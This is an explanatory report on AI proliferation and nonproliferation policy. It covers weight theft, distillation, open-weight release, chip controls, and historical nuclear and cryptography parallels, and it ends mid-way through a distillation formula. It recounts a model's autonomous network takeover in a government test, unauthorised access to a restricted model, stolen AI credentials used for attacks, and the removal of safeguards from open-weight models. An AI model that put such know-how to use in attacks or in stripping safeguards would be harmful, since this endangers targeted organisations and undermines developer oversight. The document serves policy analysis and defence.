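# Rebuilding Dangerous AI Systems: How Capabilities Spread and What Nonproliferation Can Do

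## What a dangerous AI system is and how others can obtain one

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first achieved it to other companies, governments, groups and individuals. Nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, is the attempt to stop that spread. Its tools include guarding a developer's files against thieves, restricting sales of advanced chips, keeping research secret and limiting who may use a model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld a model from general release, partly because of how well the model could attack computer systems. Other developers then knew that such a model was possible. The debate over nonproliferation is about whether anyone can keep those developers, and eventually criminals or terrorists, from getting one, and for how long.

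### How developers make a model

The systems discussed here are general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, operate a computer. Each model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple, connected processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these weights. The finished set of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

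The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed this material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the weights, and the model gradually acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, developers turn this base model into a capable assistant or agent by training it on selected examples and using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of labour. Finally, engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and to software ("scaffolding") that lets it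 plan and act over many steps.

Running a finished model also takes computing power, or compute, and it takes more when the model reasons at length before answering. During 2025, developers got more of their gains from post-training and this extra compute, and less from making models bigger. The shift matters to anyone hoping to rebuild a capability, because a small team might use fine-tuning and scaffolding to strengthen a public base model without paying for base training. Both methods are relatively cheap, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND.

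The same study names compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs. "Algorithms" here covers network design, data-cleaning methods, the training recipe and other know-how. All three inputs require skilled people and money. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company's whole research programme costs much more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Epoch AI infers that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. An earlier Epoch AI study put hardware at 47–67% of the development cost of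 key models of the GPT-4 generation, with research staff among the other costs.

### In what sense such a system is a weapon

People who call an AI system a weapon mean that it gives its user an ability to do serious harm, not that the file of numbers is harmful by itself. Most of the discussion is about two such abilities: hacking without human help, and guiding a novice towards a dangerous pathogen.

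The evidence on hacking is the more direct of the two. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes its tests of the model that Anthropic withheld. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. But the testers had given the model access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once inside. It could not determine from this test whether the model would succeed against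 well-defended ones. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks as a primary reason for offering it only through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing.

For biology, the evidence is about the quality of the advice models give. Models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is harder to say how far a novice with good advice would get, because it is difficult to assess how much the need for materials still holds novices back, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

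An AI system is dangerous because of its level of ability, which many different models may reach and which defenders can also use. The danger also depends on conditions outside the system. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese policy scholars, Qi Haotian argues that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and materials are easy to get across borders.

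### Who might build one

Possible builders range from one person to a government, with enormously different budgets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) ranks attackers by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. The ranking concerns theft, so it is only a rough guide to who could build a model, but it illustrates how widely resources vary.

| Builder | Resources for one operation, on RAND's scale | Unaffiliated? |
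|---|---|---|
| One person | Days to weeks of work, $1,000 to $10,000 | Yes |
| Criminal or terrorist group | About ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Yes, unless it works for a state weapons programme |
| Company | No general category | Yes, if independent of the original developer and of state weapons programmes |
| Small state | For a capable intelligence agency, about 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | No |

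An unaffiliated group has no ties to the original developer or to a state weapons programme. International law uses a similar term, "non-state actor". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, about a Security Council resolution against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This term is wider than "unaffiliated" because it would include an employee who steals from the original developer.

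The line is less clear in practice than the table suggests. Qi notes that models, talent, cloud services and open-source tools all cross borders, and that private companies often sit between state regulation and non-state use. The same firm may sell to an army and later publish its work for everyone.

A large independent company therefore counts as unaffiliated, and so does a gang of ten. When a rival company rebuilds a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), it shows that a builder can manage without the original developer's help, but very little about whether the gang could do the same. RAND's $1 million is less than a hundredth of what a leading system costs to develop from scratch. Some criminal groups surely have more money than they would put into one operation, but the gap is wide. Well-funded companies have done the best-documented rebuilding so far, and small groups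 gained the capabilities when somebody released the results.

### Four routes to the same capability

**Downloading** is the easiest route. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then copy, run and modify them. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publication is irreversible because users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored on private machines. Pan and Cheng (2025) make the same point about weapons of mass destruction in *Unleashing AI for Peace*. Once a capable model runs on local hardware, its developer can no longer detect misuse or enforce limits on its answers. Running an open-weight model also costs little. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its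 simulated network attack cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable one.

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes a commercial reason for a company to give away a top model it paid to develop. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights within days. Other firms could then run the model on their own machines, which would spread it well beyond what Moonshot could serve and help it compete with American rivals.

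**Theft** means taking the weights, or the know-how behind them, without permission. A thief with the weights needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture (the structure of the network), which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights. Someone who steals a training recipe still needs chips, data and engineers, but as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, a good recipe can improve every later model that its new owner trains, whereas stolen weights provide one model.

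A builder can also **reverse engineer a model through its answers**. This is usually done by distillation, in which the builder puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the replies. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Distillation works even on closed-weight models because it needs only their answers. Because it depends on a teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model. RAND lists distillation among the ways to take someone else's model, though much of it is legitimate, as when a company trains a small model on the answers of its own large one.

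**Independent reconstruction** means building a system with the same capability without the original's weights, code or answers. The builder works from public research, its own experiments and whatever the original developer has let slip.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. A leaked model can involve both theft and downloading, so it makes sense to classify each recipient by what they had to do to get it. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Whoever first passed on the weights without permission belongs under theft. People who later downloaded a copy from a public website needed no more skill than they would for an official release, so they belong under downloading.

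A model trained partly on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, is harder to classify. If its builder deliberately collected those answers, the model is not an independent reconstruction, even if the builder did most of the other work, because it depended on access to the original. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this happened. When British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, the trade publication The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation. That is a conjecture about how Moonshot trained the model, and it is not enough to classify Kimi K3 confidently either way.

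A team that has read only the announcement of a system is doing independent reconstruction, because it has none of the system's weights, code or answers. It can still learn from public information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from published test results. They add that the general idea of a reasoning model was easy to spot from outside, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. If the team questions the model and trains on its replies, its work becomes reverse engineering.

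### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Policies called nonproliferation can have quite different prospects depending on what they target. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier means the best models at a given time, while a fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, that stays the same as the frontier advances.

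Reaching the frontier of AI keeps getting more expensive, while matching a level that somebody has already reached gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

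Toner considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but far more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. While only one company has a capability, guarding the frontier also guards that capability. Once the frontier moves on, guarding it no longer guards the older capability, which is the one a terrorist would be looking for.

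Toner acknowledges the objection that the frontier may be what counts after all, because defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. She thinks this defense can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time society has to prepare before a known capability becomes widely available.

### The argument against relying on nonproliferation

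Toner accepts that AI is advancing quickly in fields such as coding and science, that it could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society is not ready to stop them. She rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the risk. She is arguing against a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse, all with no end date.

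The opposing argument starts from the same fear:

1. A demonstration tells others enough to aim for the same capability.
2. The cost of that capability falls until dangerous groups can pay it, or someone who can pay gives the result away.
3. Controls delay this but cannot prevent it.
4. A group with such a system could do catastrophic damage.

Therefore nonproliferation cannot be the lasting safeguard.

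Premise 1 is only that others can try to obtain a dangerous AI system, not that they will succeed. Premise 2 is that a dangerous group could get the capability in either of two ways. The group may build the system itself once the price is low enough, or it may wait for a richer builder to publish one. Evidence that one could happen is not necessarily evidence that the other could.

Premise 3 justifies the word "lasting" in the conclusion. Someone could accept the other three premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that some control, such as one on chips, will last for as long as anyone needs it. Premise 4 explains why the conclusion matters. It also implicitly assumes that at least one group with the system would want to use it this way, an assumption that Toner's version makes explicit.

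The conclusion doesn't rule out controls that delay when a capability becomes widely available, and Toner herself favours limited, targeted efforts to do this. It also applies only to people who misuse AI. Toner excludes the danger that an AI system itself escapes human control, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to that danger as it went along.

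## What others learn from a demonstration, and what they must still work out

The first premise of the argument is that a demonstration tells others enough to aim for the same capability. Rivals may learn only that the capability is possible. They may also learn which approach worked, or obtain the detailed recipe or the finished system. Each would save them a different part of the work.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, as it spreads. Specifics such as a bomb blueprint create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without a blueprint, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Bostrom counts bare demonstrations as idea hazards, since someone is more likely to build a nuclear bomb once people have seen that it is possible. Pointing out the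 best way to do harm creates an attention hazard, even if the information is already public, because it saves others from searching through countless options.

Bostrom also counts knowledge contained in a company's processes and organisation, which a competitor may imitate. The typology has no separate entry for the finished object. This omission matters little for most weapons, because someone who steals a bomb gets only that bomb. It matters more for AI models, because a model's weights are information and anyone who gets them can make more copies.

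| What gets out | Atomic bomb | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| That it is possible | The destruction of Hiroshima | An announcement with test results |
| Which approach works | The official history of the project | A paper outlining the training method |
| The recipe | Design details from spies | Training code, data and settings |
| The finished object | A bomb, which works once | The weights, which anyone can copy |

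### The atomic bomb after August 1945

The United States secretly tested its first nuclear device in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Three weeks later an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, and the world knew that such a bomb worked. On August 12 the US Army released an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics and described the industrial methods the project had tried for producing its explosive material, but it contained almost nothing about the bomb's design. The censors' rule was roughly that Smyth could include what other scientists already knew or could soon find out. Even so, readers learned which of several very expensive methods the Americans had built factories for, which was useful to any government about to choose its own. A Russian edition came out in early 1946.

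The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Espionage makes this a poor test of the premise. Soviet agents had reported in 1941 that British scientists thought a bomb feasible. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that the work had become secret. Bostrom warns that trying to hide an idea can reveal its value, as happened here. The Soviet Union had a small programme running by 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, then gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the device tested in 1949 was nearly a copy.

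Nobody can say exactly how much time the spies saved. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. In the early years they were also short of uranium, which no blueprint could provide. If Holloway is right, a state with first-rate physicists and an almost unlimited budget would have needed six or seven years without the spies' information, compared with the four it took with their help.

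Hiroshima probably did more to increase the Soviet bomb program's funding than to advance its physics. Soviet scientists already believed that a fission bomb was possible, but Stalin had to decide whether one was worth a large share of a ruined economy. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee with power to take almost any resource it needed. A demonstration in AI could similarly influence investors and ministers as much as engineers.

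### Discovery without a leak

Sometimes a second inventor needs no demonstration. In ordinary encryption, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement, because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis, of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he didn't find a practical way to do it. In 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem and solved it almost at once. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a related method for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

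GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a key-agreement method in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same scheme as Cocks. As far as anyone knows, none of them had a hint from GCHQ. Secrecy therefore gave the agency a lead of about six years on the idea and less than four on a working scheme.

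Both at GCHQ and in open research, someone first had the idea and someone else then made it work. The second step took GCHQ's few cleared mathematicians more than three years and the open researchers about one. More people could try once the idea was public, as one would expect of an idea hazard. The case is a limited guide to bombs or large AI models, because building those requires factories or chips, whereas these inventors needed little more than pencil and paper. It is also a single case, and secret inventions that nobody found again may still be secret.

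Security researchers have measured how often different people independently find the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 exploits (code that uses such flaws to attack) that a private group had collected over 14 years. For a typical stock of secret flaws, outsiders had found and disclosed under 1% after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year. When the full 14 years were treated as one period, the figure was 40%.

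*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in software developers' records. Of 2,679 flaws, most of them serious, 12.7% were reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. For OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, it was 3.5%, based on two duplicates among 57 flaws.

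The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart compared one private collection with what became public. They suggest that people who build exploits look for different flaws from people who report them, and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, including cases where one of the reports came from Google's own automated testing. Their count also effectively stops once the developer publishes a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. Records can also miss rediscoveries. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

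Neither study could count flaws that someone found and kept secret. The security blogger hboeck objected that, without access to everyone else's secret collections, Ablon and Bogart could not know how many of the group's flaws others had discovered. The objection is correct, so 5.7% is more like a minimum than an estimate of all rediscovery.

These figures also predate the use of capable AI models to search for flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. Duplicate reports of the same bug by two people, which he said had never happened before, were arriving daily. Another kernel maintainer, Greg KH (2026), reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the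 LLM Age* that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now instructs people to treat any bug they find with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find it at the same time, "often on the same day".

None of this gives a rate comparable to the 2017 figures, and more reports would produce more duplicates anyway. But Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, attributed the duplicates to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Rediscovery rates depend on how similar the searchers are. AI developers who hand their research to similar agents may well start to find the same training tricks for the same reason, although nobody has measured this.

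Knowing where to look can also make software flaws much easier to find. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) work for AISLE, a company with its own AI flaw-finder. In *HoF-Bench*, they gave ten small, cheap models the files containing each of 95 flaws that the company's system had discovered, without describing the flaws. The best model found 65 of them over four attempts, and an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62. The models didn't have to choose the right files out of a large project, which was a substantial part of the original work.

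Eleven of AISLE's 95 flaws, however, were missed by every model, even in the setting that gave the models more information. Nine of the eleven were in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a similar experiment on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason not to assume that telling a model where to look always removes most of the difficulty.

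### What documents leave out

A builder may have the right idea, and even a good description of it, and still lack the skill to carry it out. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and personal contact rather than from documents. The history of Los Alamos gives a rough sense of how much work remains between knowing the principles and having a weapon. In April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber introduced new arrivals to the principles of bomb design in five lectures. The laboratory took another 27 months to reach its first test.

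Much of that time went on questions nobody had answered before. Later builders could expect the work to be easier, and in 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, another American weapons centre, set out to learn how much easier. In the Nth Country Experiment, it paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified information. The laboratory gave them basic computing and technical support. Their goal was a bomb powerful enough that having a few would give a small country more influence abroad.

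The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work spread over two and a half years. The surviving summary is heavily censored, but the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible. So twenty years after Hiroshima, three people without experience could produce a plausible design from the public literature, with an amount of labour that almost any government could supply.

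The three physicists produced only a design on paper. They did not have to machine any parts or obtain nuclear material, which had taken up most of the money and labour of the Manhattan Project. They also had doctorates and the support of a weapons laboratory, unlike a random criminal gang. The experiment shows that secrecy about design was a weak barrier by the 1960s, but it did not test the barrier posed by materials.

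The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put much more weight on skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on interviews with American weapon designers to argue that good design depends on judgement, which people acquire over years of practice with experienced colleagues. For example, computer simulations leave out some of the physics, and a designer has to know when to distrust them. If governments stopped testing weapons and training designers, this judgement would be lost as the designers died, and a later generation would have to reinvent nuclear weapons instead of relying on written records. In that sense, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, the world could "uninvent" them.

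They also pointed out that later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, although copying should have been much faster than inventing if the written recipe were enough. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima, even with a stolen design. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

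MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that reinventing the bomb would be easier than inventing it, since the new designers would know it could work and would have better computers. There are stronger objections to their case for uninvention. Britain spent far less than the United States had, and both Britain and the Soviet Union needed years to build plants for the nuclear material, so their slowness may reflect money and industry more than missing skill. The first five nuclear powers all succeeded in their first test, which would be surprising if a basic bomb demanded rare judgement. South Africa later built six bombs of a simple design and never carried out a full test. The case for uninvention looks better for compact, advanced weapons than for crude ones, and a crude one would be enough for most of the groups that people worry about.

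Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the standard example of a group that had plenty of money and determination but not enough skill. Its thousands of members included trained scientists. From 1990 it repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, but investigators found no casualties from any of these attempts. It also spent tens of millions of dollars on chemical weapons, largely on a plant that was meant to make nerve agent by the ton but never worked properly. The group still made enough nerve agent to kill about twenty people and injure thousands in two attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

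Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They found gaps in members' hands-on knowledge. They also found that the group's hierarchy, which had made the programmes easy to start and fund, distorted how members developed and assessed the weapons. A better-run group with the same documents might have done more damage. AI advice might also close some of the gap in hands-on knowledge, and researchers have begun to test this with novices in laboratories. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. Aum's record therefore supports the view that weapons programmes are hard, but it gives no assurance that the next one will fail.

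### What AI developers keep to themselves

AI companies once published much of what they did. But OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Developers now withhold much of the detail about how they filter and mix data, which tasks and rewards they use in post-training, and how they keep very large training runs stable. They also know what failed in their experiments and unreleased models, which Epoch AI estimates made up much of OpenAI's research spending.

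In 2022, researchers at Meta gave outsiders an unusual view of this work by publishing their training logbook along with their model, OPT-175B. They had trained it to match GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, its architecture and an outline of its training data, so Meta's team knew the approach and much of the recipe. Training still took about two months on nearly 1,000 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and when the training became unstable, engineers changed the settings by hand and tried again. The logbook let later teams read about problems that had surprised Meta's.

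This kind of knowledge is easier to write down than a bomb designer's. Engineers do nearly all the work on computers, which can record the code, the settings and the results. A small experiment may give an answer within hours. "Uninventing" a large language model would therefore be far less plausible than the project MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because too much of the knowledge already exists in files. But only a few organisations can afford to practise on tens of thousands of chips, and a team cannot learn everything about a run that size from smaller ones.

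Employees who change companies carry the knowledge that a demonstration doesn't reveal, and Bostrom lists hiring them away as one way a competitor learns a firm's secrets. Former OpenAI staff, including leading contributors to GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and two years later the company was selling a rival model. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and released their first model within about half a year of starting the company. Employees who leave may not take code or documents with them, but they remember which approaches wasted months of work. Such moves mostly benefit other companies. A criminal group would struggle to hire people who can earn millions legally, and would have to wait until their knowledge reached the public in papers or released models.

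Some AI companies still publish papers on their training methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1. These papers are more useful to readers who have already trained large models, because they can fill in what is omitted. It is an open question whether other readers can now get that expertise from an AI system.

### How far AI agents supply the missing skill

Reproducing a published result without the original code is a good test of what others must still work out, because the agent has only the written method and must supply the rest. In *PaperBench* (2025), researchers at OpenAI gave agents 20 machine-learning papers to replicate this way. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. On a subset of three papers, human researchers with doctoral-level training reached 41% after 48 hours. Those agents are now several generations old, so their score is best treated as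 a baseline.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a later paper by two of the people behind that test, measured something closer to a researcher's judgement. It set eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second, fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

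They scored efficiency by comparing the computing time that the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing time used, improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

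A builder also doesn't need a separate agent for the code. When Claude Opus 4.8 both designed and carried out the experiments, its multiplier was 0.80, nearly the same as the 0.84 it scored when the work was divided, and the cost of AI services fell from $190 to $101 per attempt. Since the human standard was the best attempt on each problem, 0.80 is close to the level of a strong specialist.

The models did this without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better solutions combined published methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either. Relying on known methods may seriously limit how fast AI can push the frontier forward, but it matters much less for someone trying to rebuild a known capability, because somebody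 else has already done the inventing.

A rebuilder who wants to match a published test score also has a ready measure of success, at least if the test itself is public, while a developer working towards a capability that nobody has shown before has to invent one. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to judge their own progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance.

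Agents do less well when they have to come up with a plan themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with the work that human researchers went on to do. The models matched the ideas in that work at only 18% of the human level. They could take up a field's tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches its researchers pursued. This is a problem for a would-be copier, because a demonstration reveals the general direction but not the concrete approach. An approach can work even if no human researchers chose it, so a low match doesn't prove that the proposals would fail. But the study's blinded expert reviewers also rated the AI proposals lower on expected success, so the weakness is probably real. TasteVal suggests that agents can make up for some of it by trying things and measuring the results.

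AI models are also mediocre judges of research they cannot test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human. Even on TasteVal, the models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

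A small group may now be able to buy research skill for a few hundred dollars that it could never have hired. Two of the strongest closed-weight models refused one of the eight TasteVal problems, so developers may be able to deny some of this help to some users, but refusals are a weaker obstacle in open-weight models. The group would still need to obtain the chips itself. Because every TasteVal problem fits on one chip, the results do not show whether an agent could have kept a thousand chips working on the same model for two months, as Meta's engineers did.

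## Copying a model by theft or by training on its answers

Someone who steals a finished model's weights avoids the kind of training run that Meta's engineers had to manage. Training another model on the finished model's answers avoids only part of that work. The builder still needs a base model, some chips and people who know how to use them, but the original developer has already done much of the difficult post-training.

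### Why weights are worth stealing

A model's weights hold the result of all the computing, data and research that went into it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The weights take up only a few terabytes, so they fit on ordinary hard drives.

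The size of a model's weights helps defenders a little, because a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that store them. At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes would take 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. Some experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

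### Who could steal them

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers had already used the great majority of them against real organisations. Some are purely digital, and others involve bribery, burglary or a compromised supplier. The team sorted attackers into five classes and described the security level (SL) a developer would need to stop each one.

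| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, terrorist group or insider | Up to $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed group, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million | 4 |
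| SL5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which builds on RAND's levels, is a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements for data centres.

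*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3 now. In its published plan, Google DeepMind recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic at one point aimed to resist theft by states, although *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* doubted that the company was on track. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Both the SL3 estimate and the doubt about Anthropic are outsiders' judgements. Companies also can't publish much about their defences without helping thieves.

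If frontier developers' security is at about SL3, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal a model's weights, but a determined intelligence agency would probably succeed. Mainly states would then be able to steal models, though a gang might still get the weights later if a state's copy leaked.

### Known thefts and break-ins

No theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

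The known cases involve access to a model, or know-how, rather than weights. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. This reportedly happened on the day Anthropic launched the restricted programme meant to control who used the model. A developer that notices such a group can shut it out, but nobody can take back stolen weights.

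Criminals also steal access from paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, who took a victim's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This required far less skill than breaking into an AI company would have.

Know-how also leaks through employees. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee may be able to pass on a valuable research insight in a brief conversation, so computer security alone cannot protect it. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few employees have all of it, though this would also slow the company's own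 research.

### How distillation works

Distillation requires no break-in. The builder writes or collects many prompts, sends them to the teacher model and saves the replies. The builder then discards the bad replies, for example by checking the answers to maths problems. Finally, the builder trains the student to make the remaining replies more likely.

The training procedure measures how unlikely the student finds each reply with a quantity called the loss:

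L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the teacher's reply, and θ stands for the student's weights. p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts θ to reduce L.

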